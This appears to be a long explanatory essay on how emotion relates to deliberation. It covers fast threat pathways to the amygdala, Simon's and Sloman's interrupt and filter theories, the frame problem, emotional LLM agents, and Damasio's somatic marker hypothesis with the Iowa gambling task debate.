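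| Pulvinar | 60–80 ms |
| Frontal eye fields (cortex) | 40–70 ms |
| Inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects | 60–85 ms |
| Amygdala | 100–200 ms |

Parts of the cortex respond as early as the pulvinar and well before the amygdala. A neuron's response reflects evaluation only once it differs between threatening and harmless sights. In the monkey amygdala, this difference took 120 to 250 milliseconds to appear.

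The cortex can be this fast because signals don't have to pass through every stage of visual processing. Some connections skip stages, and each stage skipped saves about 10 milliseconds, roughly what the low road saves a rat. In the "multiple-waves" model that Pessoa and Adolphs prefer, coarse information travels along many paths at once, reaching regions that help to assess value, and finer detail follows. A crude response still comes before an accurate one, as in LeDoux's account, but the crude response is no longer neatly assigned to an old emotional system under the cortex and the accurate one to the cortex.

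### Recordings from inside the amygdala

One of the strongest arguments against the low road was the lack of any early response to fear in the primate amygdala. *A fast pathway for fear in human amygdala* (Méndez-Bértolo et al., 2016) reports such a response, recorded with electrodes inside the human brain. The amygdala began to respond to fearful faces 74 milliseconds after they appeared, but did not respond this early to happy or neutral ones. The visual cortex responded to fear considerably later. The early amygdala response also depended on the coarse content of the faces, as the low-road theory predicts.

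Recordings show that the amygdala can respond to fear at 74 milliseconds, much earlier than critics thought, but the timing alone doesn't establish whether the signal came through the cortex. Pessoa and Adolphs cite a human study in which the fastest visual responses, probably in the primary visual cortex, began just under 60 milliseconds after the image. Even with the shortcuts they describe, a signal starting there would need about three more steps to reach the amygdala, and at 10 milliseconds a step it would arrive at about 90. That favours the low road. However, some connections skip the primary visual cortex, and a signal using one of them might save a step and arrive at around 80, which is too close to 74 to rule out with such rough figures.

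In *Functional Evidence for a Dual Route to Amygdala*, Garrido and colleagues (2012) recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and compared two models of how the signals had spread. One model had only a cortical route, and the other added a subcortical route. The model with both routes fitted better, and the subcortical route mattered most in the early part of the response. This is evidence for the subcortical route, or low road, but it depends on the two models being sound and does not rule out other cortical models that include shortcuts.

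In the recordings by Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues, fearful faces produced the early response but photographs of arousing scenes did not, so the recordings also fit the walker's case less well than they might seem to. A fearful face is a sign that somebody else has seen something frightening. The best evidence about snakes comes from monkeys. *Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala* reports that the combined activity of 95 neurons distinguished snakes and emotional faces within 100 milliseconds, again on the basis of coarse features. The neurons responded less to large carnivores and birds of prey, so they do not detect danger in general.

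Researchers also disagree about whether the fast signal has to be coarse. In *Investigating the hemiretinal asymmetry in emotion processing*, electrical recordings from the scalp showed that people processed fearful faces rapidly whether the pictures contained coarse or fine detail. Coarse detail sped up processing only for neutral faces. A coarse signal also may not be enough to recognise a threat. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* argues that recognising real objects requires a system that can identify the same object under changing conditions and distinguish it from similar ones, and that nobody has found these abilities in a subcortical pathway. A defender of the low road can answer that the walker doesn't need to recognise a snake to jump, because the response only has to be triggered reliably by snakes, even if sticks may trigger it too.

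The newest studies test whether the theory extends beyond pictures of frightened people. *An auditory "low road" for threat processing in humans* proposes a route that is sensitive to rapid changes in sound. LeDoux's evidence was strongest for hearing, and the objection that vision works differently does not apply there. In *Distinct Visual Pathways of Threat Retrieval in Fear‐Conditioned Faces*, Weidner, Götze and colleagues (2026) taught 68 people to associate faces with neutral expressions with threat. People cannot have evolved to fear these particular faces. Participants' ratings and an electrical response associated with encoding faces both confirmed that the training had worked. Scalp recordings like these can show that the visual system responds differently to a newly threatening face, but they are poor at locating the source of a signal.

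### A woman without an amygdala

If fast evaluation happens in the amygdala, a person without an amygdala should be unable to do it. A rare disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of S.M.'s brain, and she cannot recognise fear in other people's faces. In *Intact rapid detection of fearful faces in the absence of the amygdala*, Tsuchiya, Moradi and colleagues (2009) tested whether she could still detect fearful faces quickly.

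In one test, a flashing pattern shown to one eye hid a face shown to the other. The face slowly gained contrast while the pattern faded, and S.M. pressed a button as soon as she could see it. Fearful faces usually become visible sooner than happy ones, and the difference was as large for her as for seven healthy people of similar background. She also found fearful faces among distractors at a normal speed. Tsuchiya and colleagues concluded that the amygdala isn't essential for the early stages of processing fear, and that it affects recognition and social judgement instead.

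Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, argued instead that S.M.'s performance doesn't show that she could quickly detect a threat to herself, because a fearful face doesn't threaten the person looking at it. An angry face is a better test, and two patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides did not give angry faces the usual priority. With so few patients, neither result is secure. S.M.'s result may also have arisen because wide-open eyes are easier to see. If so, the brain could bring a fearful face to awareness sooner without having evaluated it.

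### Zajonc, Lazarus and the word "cognition"

Psychologists were debating whether evaluation could precede thought long before they could record from the amygdala. In 1980 the social psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in *Feeling and Thinking: Preferences Need No Inferences* that people can evaluate something before they know what it is, and that feeling and cognition are partly separate systems. His evidence included an experiment in which he and William Kunst-Wilson flashed irregular octagons at people for one millisecond each, then showed them pairs of shapes, one old and one new. Participants recognized the old shape 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60% of the time.

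The stress researcher Richard Lazarus replied that emotion always depends on appraisal. In his view, a person feels fear only if she in some way sees the situation as a threat to something she cares about. In the 1960s, he and his colleagues had shown people a film of a painful initiation rite, and viewers had weaker bodily signs of stress when the soundtrack played down the pain. This showed that appraisal can change an emotional response, which Zajonc could accept, but not that every emotional response requires appraisal.

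Much of the dispute was about what counts as "cognition". Lazarus did not require an appraisal to be deliberate, rational or even conscious. Zajonc reserved "cognition" for processing that transforms sensory input, and thought that some simple features might trigger a feeling more or less directly. Suppose that 80 milliseconds after the shape comes into view, some part of the walker's visual system has separated thin curved things from everything else, and this starts her jump. Zajonc could call this evaluation without cognition, because she hasn't recognised anything or drawn any conclusion, while Lazarus could call the sorting itself a primitive appraisal. They could therefore disagree about whether cognition came first even if they agreed about every event in her brain.

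Both men agreed that evaluation can happen without conscious reasoning. But if cognition includes registering anything at all about the stimulus, even the octagon experiment involves it, since people could not have favoured the old shapes unless their brains had kept some trace of them. The factual question between these extremes is how much the brain has to work out about an object before it can evaluate it. The monkey recordings suggest that it has to work out something, because the neurons responded less to scrambled pictures of snakes. The low road seemed to support Zajonc because it bypasses the cortex, but it supports him only if all cognition takes place in the cortex.

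### A threat response without fear

LeDoux came to think that people had misunderstood his work. His later distinction between threat responses and conscious fear contradicts popular accounts that made the amygdala the brain's fear centre, as though the direct route produced the feeling of fear. In the version that *Understanding Emotions* describes, the amygdala belongs to the subcortical circuits that control the responses, while the feeling comes from the cortex, especially prefrontal regions, and depends on the person's awareness of being in danger (LeDoux's higher-order theory of consciousness).

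Because the defensive response and the feeling of fear are separate, each can occur without the other. The walker may leap off the path and feel afraid only once she is safe. In bed that night, she may imagine a snakebite and feel afraid with nothing to jump away from. So an amygdala response at 74 milliseconds is evidence of when the brain starts to detect a threat, but not of when, or whether, the person feels fear.

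LeDoux reserves the word "emotion" for conscious feelings, so he considers the low road a theory of defence, not of emotion. Other researchers, including those who study how people escape from predators, still call the defensive circuits "fear" circuits.

### From planning to reflex

A prey animal that sees a predator is sometimes better off waiting before it flees, because fleeing takes time away from feeding or mating. As the predator approaches, staying becomes more dangerous and the animal loses less by leaving, so the best time to run is when the danger of staying equals the loss from leaving. The animal therefore has time to plan when the predator is distant, but may not when it is close.

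In *When Fear Is Near*, Mobbs, Petrovic and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of fourteen people as they steered a blue triangle through a maze while a computer-controlled circle chased them. If the circle caught them, they received one electric shock or three, depending on the trial. When the circle was far away, activity was greater in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps people weigh options. As it came closer, activity shifted to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that controls rapid defensive reactions such as flight. The shift was stronger when people expected three shocks, and those who reported more dread showed more activity in the midbrain region as the circle approached.

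Later work supports one half of this shift better than the other. In *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, an approaching threat increased activity in the brainstem, the insula and several other regions, but no region became more active as the threat moved away. The reactive mode can help someone leap off a path but can also make it harder to find the way through a maze. In a follow-up to the maze study, described in *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, people made more steering errors when harm was imminent, and these errors led to their capture.

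In a chase, a closer predator also leaves less time to respond, so Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018), in *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, varied when virtual predators attacked. Twenty-eight participants watched a predator approach along a runway and chose when to press a button to flee. The longer they waited, the more money they earned, but if the predator attacked first, they lost the money for that trial and were shocked. The predator's colour showed whether it tended to attack from far away, which forced an early decision, or from close up. Before the trials, participants also learned whether capture would mean one shock or two.

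The shock level matters because someone who works through the consequences should often flee earlier when capture is worse. Suppose that leaving now earns 4 points for certain, while waiting longer earns 10 but gives the predator a 50% chance of attacking first. If one shock is as bad as losing 1.5 points, waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 points, so waiting is slightly better. If capture brings two shocks, waiting is worth only 3.5 points, so leaving is better.

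People adjusted in this way for predators that attacked from close up, but not for those that attacked from far away. Attacks from far away were associated with activity in the periaqueductal gray and the midcingulate cortex, a region that links motives to movement. Attacks from close up were associated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus, which stores memories that can help with planning. Qi and colleagues call the first group of regions the "reactive fear" circuit and the second the "cognitive fear" circuit.

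People in the experiment may still have been thinking when they faced an early attacker. Escape was impossible once an attack began, so nobody could succeed by reacting quickly to it. People could have planned in advance, because they knew the predator's type and the size of the shock before it appeared, and it typically crept forward for between 4 and 10 seconds before attacking. They could also have deliberated and still ignored the shock level. If each shock in the example were only as bad as losing half a point, waiting would be better whether capture meant one shock or two. When people faced early attackers, activity in the midcingulate cortex was higher on the trials where they chose closer to the best possible moment, which is more than a simple reflex would require.

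Sudden threats can also leave room for planning. Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Functional sophistication in human escape*, exposed 59 people to 13 natural threats in virtual reality. Whether and when they fled depended on what the threat was, how soon it would reach them and where it seemed to be heading. They changed their escape goals when the surroundings changed, and could add new actions to their escape. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, a review of animal research, also treats escape as flexible, with separate decisions involved in detecting a threat, starting to flee and carrying out the escape. The walker may jump almost automatically and still take account of the ditch beside the path in her next few steps.

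### What kind of bypass this is

This evidence best supports the claim that evaluation can act before deliberation. A brain signal that distinguishes a fearful face from a happy one within 74 milliseconds comes too early for the person to have compared any options. This holds whether the signal travels under the cortex or through it, so Pessoa and Adolphs's objection weakens the case for the low road more than the case for a shortcut. The support is still indirect in humans, because the electrodes recorded activity in the amygdala rather than escape behavior, and nobody timed the patients' deliberation for comparison.

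There is less evidence that evaluation replaces deliberation. The size of the shock made no difference to how people responded to early attackers. A stored response would produce this result, but so might a plan made before the trial. People also planned their escapes in the virtual-reality experiments, which they should not have done if evaluation had replaced deliberation. The studies also do not show whether threat narrows the options people deliberate about. The tests with fearful and angry faces concern what people notice first, and none of the escape experiments recorded which courses of action people considered.

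## How emotion interrupts one task for another

When the walker saw the shape on the path, she stopped thinking about where to have lunch and started thinking about the shape. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1967) argued that any mind that works on one thing at a time needs a mechanism for switching like this, and that much of what people call emotion is that mechanism at work. He was replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had criticized computer programs for having no feelings and usually a single goal, whereas human thinking is bound up with feelings and serves many motives at once.

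### Why a waiting list is not enough

In Simon's theory, the mind is a serial processor. It can affect only about seven items in its memory in a tenth of a second, so it has to do anything complicated in sequence. Its goals form a hierarchy. To walk to the 1400 block, a person repeatedly walks a block and crosses an intersection, and to walk a block she puts one foot in front of the other. Every step serves the goal at the top, which makes such a system single-minded.

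An agent that does one task at a time can still serve many needs if it keeps a waiting list. Someone who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish the letter and then eat. This works as long as her needs take up only a small part of her time and each one arises well before it becomes critical. Hunger can usually wait, but if a car comes towards her as she crosses the road and she finishes planning her letter before avoiding it, she will be run over.

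Simon therefore added an interrupt system. Some processing must continue alongside the main task to notice urgent conditions and set that task aside when necessary. Sudden noises and movements can trigger an interruption. Bodily needs can too, because they grow the longer they go unmet and eventually cross a threshold. Thoughts can also interrupt, as when someone on a train remembers that she left the stove on.

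In Simon's theory, the interruption comes before the feeling. A sudden, intense stimulus replaces the current goals with new ones, the new response often arouses the body, and the person then feels the arousal. Simon pointed out that animals still behave emotionally after substantial damage to the nerve connections that produce bodily arousal. He agreed with William James that the feeling comes from the body, but he held that the useful change of goals doesn't depend on the feeling.

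Experience reduces the need for interruptions. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to watch the road, whereas a skilled one does both and is calmer. But interruptions can defeat their purpose. If an alarm is so loud and persistent that it keeps interrupting a person's search for the exit, she may never get out.

Simon's interrupts don't correspond neatly to emotions. Hunger can interrupt a task, but many people wouldn't call it an emotion. Simon also conceded that his theory probably doesn't cover the intense emotion of listening to music, where the arousal doesn't come from an interruption.

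### The alarm and the filter

An agent that responded to every alarm would never finish anything. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman developed a remedy, which Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, describe. The agent quickly estimates the "insistence" of each new goal, a rough measure of its importance and urgency, and a filter holds back the less insistent goals while the agent is busy with something that matters. Combined with Simon's interrupts, this gives the following procedure:

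1. While the agent works on its current goal, cheap monitors run in parallel, each checking for a particular condition.
2. A monitor that detects its condition proposes a new goal and scores its insistence by a rule of thumb.
3. The filter compares the score with a threshold, which rises when the current task is critical.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the agent saves its place in the current task and adopts the new goal. Otherwise it carries on, and the monitor keeps checking.
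5. After dealing with the new goal, the agent resumes the old task or abandons it.

Suppose a delivery robot has a motor that fails at 100°C. Its heat monitor calculates an insistence by dividing the motor's importance, set at 80, by the minutes left before failure at the current rate of warming. The robot interrupts its delivery if the insistence exceeds a threshold, which is 10 on the pavement and 50 on a road crossing. (All these numbers are invented.) On the pavement, the motor reaches 80°C and is warming by 5°C a minute, so it has four minutes left. The insistence is 80 ÷ 4 = 20, and the robot pulls over to let the motor cool.

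If the same alarm comes when the robot is halfway across a road, its insistence of 20 is below the threshold, so the robot keeps going. Half a minute later the robot reaches the kerb, where the threshold drops to 10. The insistence has risen to about 23, so the robot stops there.

The filter can also fail. On another crossing, a loose wire makes the temperature reading jump from 60°C to 80°C in a minute. The monitor predicts failure in one more minute and gives an insistence of 80, which is above even the road threshold. The robot stops in front of the traffic to cool its motor, although the motor is not overheating.

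On a third trip, the robot is carrying urgent medicine, so its threshold is 50 throughout. The motor reaches 80°C just before a long bridge, which correctly triggers an alarm. The filter holds the alarm back until 1.6 minutes before failure, when the robot is on the bridge and two minutes from the nearest place it can stop. The motor fails, and the medicine doesn't arrive.

A lower threshold would have saved the motor but also let more faulty readings through. More careful checking could reduce both kinds of error, but it would use the time and computing power that a simple alarm is meant to save.

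A single score also hides some difficult comparisons. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish the urgency of catching a five o'clock train, which is all or nothing, from that of a late essay that loses five points a day. They also doubt that every pair of goals has a common measure. Someone may have no fixed rate for trading her health against her friendships, even though a quick score implies one. They therefore separate the filter's crude ranking from the fuller assessment that an agent may make once it attends to a goal.

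The 1991 paper proposes testing these ideas on a simulated nursemaid who looks after robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery or, if crowded together, start hitting one another. The nursemaid can't respond to every signal she receives, which makes this a demanding test for a filter, but the paper reports no results.

### Would such a robot have emotions?

*Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) argues that emotions arise when one motive disturbs the processes that another has started. A robot with many changing motives, limited resources and an unpredictable environment would need mechanisms that allow such disturbances. It couldn't consider every new motive in full, so it would need a fast way to decide which ones deserved its attention.

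An intelligent robot could need mechanisms that can produce emotions without needing the emotions themselves. Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, wrote that the necessary mechanisms are only "incidentally" capable of producing emotional states, and that feeling those states would take further machinery for self-monitoring. Many readers nevertheless took the original paper to mean that an intelligent robot needs emotions. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, for example, lists Sloman and Croucher among theorists who claim that a machine with needs and limited power would have to be emotional to survive. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, complained of "wishful thinkers" who had misread the original paper.

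Sloman disagrees with Simon, who wrote of "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion". If "emotion" means the mechanism, then emotion is useful because the mechanism is. Sloman uses the word more narrowly, for the disturbance that the mechanism sometimes causes. In that sense, emotion may be only a side effect of something useful, and it can get in the way of sensible decisions. A delivery robot, for example, would not benefit from being upset about a faulty motor.

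Sloman's approach also helps explain emotions that last much longer than an interruption. He describes grief as a disposition that may surface only occasionally, when something triggers it or when other demands on attention subside. The filter can explain this pattern. A bereaved surgeon may get through an operation without thinking of her loss because the filter's threshold is high, then be overwhelmed by it while washing her hands afterwards.

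### Signals between plans

The robot's alarm changes its goal, but nothing so far explains why an interruption should be fear on one occasion and anger on another. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) proposed that emotions are signals that occur at junctures in plans, the points where an agent's prospects of achieving its goals change. Different junctures produce different emotions, and each emotion prepares the agent for a different kind of action:

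| Juncture | Emotion | What the agent tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals are being achieved | Happiness | Continue with the plan |
| A major plan fails | Sadness | Give up or look for a new plan |
| Something threatens the agent's safety | Fear | Stop, watch and perhaps escape |
| Something blocks the current plan | Anger | Try harder or attack |
| Something tastes or smells foul | Disgust | Reject it or withdraw |

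This helps explain why the walker fears the snake, which threatens her safety, but is angry at the thief, who is interfering with her plans. Stored values alone could not explain the difference.

In this theory, an emotional signal puts the whole mind into a mode such as "stop and watch" but doesn't include what went wrong. That information has to reach the mind separately. The signal is fast because it is simple, but its simplicity also allows mistakes. A man who is angry about a cancelled train may snap at the ticket clerk because his anger prepares him to attack without identifying who is at fault.

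Oatley and Johnson-Laird place their theory in the tradition of Simon and of Sloman and Croucher, in which emotions accompany interruptions and conflicts among goals. Happiness fits this tradition awkwardly because it mostly keeps the current plan going. The idea of a juncture is broader than that of an interruption and covers more of what people call emotion, but it gives less detail about how the mind detects a juncture.

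### Deciding what is relevant

A monitor can detect only what it is designed to detect. The robot's heat monitor will detect a hot motor, but not a street fair blocking the route or a leaking parcel. Giving the robot a monitor for everything that could matter would bring back the endless computation that the monitors were supposed to avoid.

This is a version of the frame problem, which in its broad sense is the problem of how an agent finds the information relevant to its task without examining everything it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with three robots, each sent to rescue its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first pulls the wagon out but fails to consider that the bomb is on it too. The second tries to consider every side effect of its plan, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change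 the colour of the walls. The third can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room listing the thousands it intends to ignore.

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued that emotions solve this problem for people by making some things stand out. Fear would make the bomb salient, so the agent would never have to consider the colour of the walls. Dylan Evans later restated the idea as the "search hypothesis", according to which emotions help reasoning by limiting an agent's search through the possible consequences of its actions. He meant this to describe what emotions typically do, not to define emotion. Limiting the search in this way is also the clearest example of an evaluation determining what an agent deliberates about.

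Silenzi (2026), in *The frame problem in cognition, emotions, and decision-making*, divides the frame problem into promptness and adequacy. An agent has to narrow its options quickly and keep the right ones. She concludes that emotions help with promptness, but that nobody has shown they reliably discard only what is irrelevant.

Daniel Dohrn asks why emotion should choose what is relevant any better than a random process would. Markus Wild notes that people can also shorten a search by tossing a coin, asking an expert or following a rule such as "take the first". Both suspect that philosophers use emotion to fill whatever gap reason leaves. If fear makes the bomb stand out, something must already have picked out the bomb as worth fearing, and calling that process "salience" doesn't explain how it works.

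Catherine Elgin argues that emotion prevents a regress. An agent that needs a rule to choose what to consider seems to need another rule to choose that one, and so on. An agitated diner doesn't ask how she knows that smoke matters more than the menu, so the questions stop. But they would also stop if her agitation had fixed her attention on the menu, so Elgin's argument doesn't explain how she comes to attend to the right thing.

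The monitors and filter provide a mechanism for part of the problem. Evolution, learning or an engineer has set in advance which conditions to monitor, so the agent doesn't have to work this out at the time. This is enough for fires and hot motors, but it doesn't explain how a person recognises the danger in an unusual email. Moss (2016) adds in *Genes, affect, and reason* that affect in organisms belongs to evolved biological systems, so adding something similar to a robot is not straightforward. A robot with fear but no suitable set of things to fear would still ignore the bomb, or would fear the walls.

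### Fast appraisal and slow inference

Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch's computer model EMA ("EMotion and Adaptation") offers a way to connect quick alarms with more elaborate thought. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that EMA always appraises quickly and automatically, while the inference that builds the agent's picture of its situation varies in speed. If a walker's picture includes a snake, the appraisal is "danger". If a closer look shows that the snake is a stick, EMA appraises the new picture just as quickly and produces relief.

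In EMA, one appraisal system can therefore account for both a startled jump and the dread of a medical result. The patient's dread may build over a week because she keeps inferring new consequences and appraises each one immediately. Appraisal can also raise an alarm about something that takes reasoning to detect. For example, when someone works out that an email is a fraud, appraisal can make the discovery urgent, but the alarm can't come until the reasoning is done.

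According to *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), EMA's appraisals influence whether an agent keeps, adjusts or abandons its goals. The paper also describes NEMO, a planning system for robots that work with people, in which an "emotion selector" reorders subtasks according to the robot's emotional state. This is close to what Simon had in mind, although reordering subtasks is less disruptive than stopping a task halfway.

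Fu and colleagues adapted the distinction for agents that run on language models. In their simulated town, each of 25 agents has an emotional state described by three numbers, for pleasure, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). A fast update follows every round of conversation. A slow update occurs when enough significant events have accumulated, and draws on older memories and the agent's personality. Between updates, the state loses half its strength every two simulated hours. The system turns the numbers into a short description of the agent's mood and adds it to the language model's instructions.

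In one conversation, a shopkeeper and a pharmacist discuss a rumour that a man the shopkeeper dislikes may run for mayor. The shopkeeper's pleasure score rises from 0.22 to 0.72 as he finds an ally, while the pharmacist's falls from 0.22 to −0.07 as he worries about prices.

Three other language models judged the agents' behaviour over 12 simulated hours. Agents with an explicit emotional state mostly showed more consistent emotions from one encounter to the next than agents without one. With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, one judge's consistency score rose from 2.1 to 6.7 out of 10. Believability rose by 35–85% with GPT-5.2 but fell by 7–26% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the smaller model treated the description of its mood as an instruction to exaggerate. With Grok-4, empathy fell slightly. Human linguists who rated a subset of the conversations largely agreed with the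 one judge they were compared with.

Fu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, including the fading of emotions and their link to memory. They never removed only the fast updates or only the slow ones, so the gains can't be attributed to having two speeds. They also didn't measure whether an agent dropped one task for a more urgent one. To test Simon's claim directly, researchers could give agents a long task, interrupt it with both real emergencies and false alarms, and compare how agents with and without a filter handle each.

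## How gut feelings guide choices

Simon's interrupts respond to urgent events, such as a car coming down the road. Many important choices, such as whom to marry or go into business with, involve no such event and may take months. Damasio proposed that feelings guide these choices too, by marking options as good or bad while a person is only thinking about them. He called these feelings somatic markers, from the Greek word for body.

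### The somatic marker hypothesis

Suppose a woman is thinking of going into business with a charming former colleague who once let her down badly. According to Damasio's hypothesis, her decision goes roughly like this:

1. When the colleague let her down, her stomach tightened, and her brain linked that bodily state to what had happened.
2. Now she considers the partnership and imagines how it might turn out, including the colleague failing her again.
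3. The imagined outcome brings back the bodily state. Either her stomach really tightens, or her brain simulates the tightening without involving the body, which Damasio calls the "as-if loop".
4. The state marks the partnership as bad. She may notice this as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing.
5. She drops the idea, and compares the costs and benefits of whatever options remain.

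*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) quotes Damasio's description of a negative marker as an "alarm bell" and a positive one as a "beacon of incentive". Damasio thinks the brain needs the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to produce these markers. The same region was more active in Mobbs's maze study when the pursuer was still far away.

A somatic marker resembles the walker's stored value for the bend in the path, because both are quick summaries of past outcomes. But the walker's value is attached to a place she has reached, while a marker is attached to an imagined outcome, so the woman has to look ahead a little before a marker can help her. The marker then saves her from comparing every option in detail, though she still deliberates about the fewer options that remain. According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*,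 critics often overlook this and argue as if somatic markers had to be unconscious or had to replace reasoning.

### E.V.R. and the socks

Damasio developed the hypothesis to explain patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The most famous is E.V.R., whom he and Paul Eslinger described in 1985 and whom he called Elliot in his book *Descartes' Error* (1994). As Schneider and Koenigs (2017) summarize the case, E.V.R. had been prudent and responsible at home and at work. When he was 35, surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged this region on both sides.

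He still did very well on intelligence tests, but against the advice of family and friends, he put his savings into a business with a former colleague of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. He also divorced twice. Small choices could take him hours. To pick a restaurant, he would go through each one's seating plan, menu and atmosphere, then drive round to see how busy they were, and still fail to decide. He needed about two hours to get ready for work.

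*Descartes' Error* also describes a patient with similar damage who couldn't choose between two appointment dates a few days apart. He spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine. The same patient had driven in on icy roads and stayed calm when the driver ahead braked and skidded, so a missing gut reaction isn't always a disadvantage.

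Sutskever told Patel a story about a man without emotions that resembles E.V.R.'s, but he was recalling something he had read and named no source. In his version, a stroke or an accident took away all the man's emotions, after which he made very bad financial decisions and needed hours to choose his socks. E.V.R.'s brain damage came from a tumour and its removal. The record of his case does include a financial disaster and hours of indecision, but he spent those hours choosing restaurants. The closest detail to the socks is that he took two hours to get ready for work.

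The claim that he felt no emotion is more misleading than the detail about the socks. A forum post, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, questions whether his loss of emotion was complete. In the experiments by Damasio's group, patients with this kind of damage still had a bodily reaction when they won or lost money, but they didn't have one beforehand, when they were about to make a risky choice. The somatic marker hypothesis predicts this, because markers are reactions to outcomes that haven't happened yet.

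E.V.R. made bad decisions and also struggled to decide at all. Damasio's hypothesis can explain both problems, because without markers E.V.R. would have had no feeling to warn him off a bad business partner or to make one decent restaurant seem better than another. But a brain injury rarely removes only one ability. Schneider and Koenigs report that clinicians had coined the term "pseudopsychopathy" for the shallow emotions, callousness, impulsivity and irresponsibility they saw in such patients. Impulsivity alone might explain the choice of business partner, but hardly the difficulty of choosing a restaurant. A case history can't separate these explanations, so Damasio's group devised an experiment.

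### The Iowa gambling task

In the Iowa gambling task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and picks cards from four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some.

| Decks | Win per card | Losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

A and B are the bad decks, although each of their cards wins more. In each pair, one deck has small, frequent losses and the other has large, rare ones. Players don't know that the game ends after 100 cards, and they can't predict when a loss will come.

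In 1997 Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave the task to ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, in the five seconds before each choice. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, they asked players for everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it.

Bechara and colleagues divided the game into periods according to the players' answers. In the "pre-hunch" period, which began at about card 10 on average, healthy players couldn't say which decks were good, but they began to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks and to prefer the good ones. At about card 50 they began to express a hunch. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad and why. The other three never reached this stage but still played well.

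The patients reacted to wins and losses but never began to sweat before risky choices, and they kept choosing from the bad decks. Three of them did so even after working out which decks were bad.

The experiment therefore seemed to show that bodily signals can guide people before they know what they are doing, and that knowledge isn't enough to guide them without those signals. The first finding became famous, and critics challenged it before the second.

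### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said. Someone who thinks deck B might be bad may not mention it when asked something as broad as "Tell me all you know". So Maia and McClelland asked 20 students detailed questions. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result, and said how often it produced a loss and how large the losses were. They also named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one for the rest of the game. Another 20 students answered the original questions.

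Maia and McClelland used these answers to calculate what each player should have expected from a deck. If a player said that deck B paid $100 a card and that one card in ten lost $1,250, her figures implied an average of 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −$25 a card. That average is correct, and it is reason enough to avoid the deck.

Each time Maia and McClelland asked, from card 20 onwards, most students could identify one of the best decks, and more students could identify one than were choosing one. Nearly all the students who played well also gave figures that justified their choices. When Maia and McClelland put the original questions to another group, they reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997, and the two groups played about equally well. The original questions had apparently missed knowledge that the players already had.

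Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far. The order of the cards is fixed, and the $100 decks have better results early in the game. One of them pays out nine times in a row before its first loss, of $1,250, so a player who likes that deck after nine cards is responding sensibly to what she has seen.

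They also pointed out that the evidence for good play during the pre-hunch period had not reached statistical significance in the 1997 paper, so the most famous result was weak even before anyone improved the questions.

Maia and McClelland's experiment still doesn't show that conscious knowledge guided the students' choices. People can work out an answer when asked without having used it before. The researchers accept that unconscious biases might have contributed and claim only that the results can be explained without them. They also first questioned the students after 20 cards, so an unconscious preference might have appeared and become conscious before then.

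Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that the hypothesis had never depended on unconscious guidance. They said that it requires an emotion-related signal, conscious or not, and that its main support came from patients rather than from the gambling task. This is a fair account of Damasio's earlier writing. But the group titled its 1997 paper *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, so Maia and McClelland were testing a claim the group had chosen to emphasize. The timing still matters to some who use the hypothesis. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a review that discusses it alongside purely cognitive explanations, describes emotion as coming before explicit knowledge and helping to produce it.

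The defenders also saw support for their view in the new results. If players know which decks are good more reliably than they choose them, something other than knowledge must affect their choices, and it could be emotion. Maia and McClelland had instead suggested that some players may have been exploring the other decks and some may have enjoyed taking risks with play money.

### What the sweat measures

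Skin conductance measures arousal, not valence. A person may sweat before a card because she dreads it or because she is excited about it. In the original game, the bad decks also have more variable results, so the players might have been reacting to the uncertainty.

In 2002, Tomb and colleagues ran a version of the Iowa gambling task in which the good decks had the more variable results. Players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them more often. Damasio's group replied that the sweat reflected a bad feeling in the original game and a good feeling in the new one. Maia and McClelland observed that this may be right, but that sweating alone then can't indicate whether to take a card. Some other bodily signal would have to distinguish good from bad, and they knew of no evidence from Damasio's group for such a signal.

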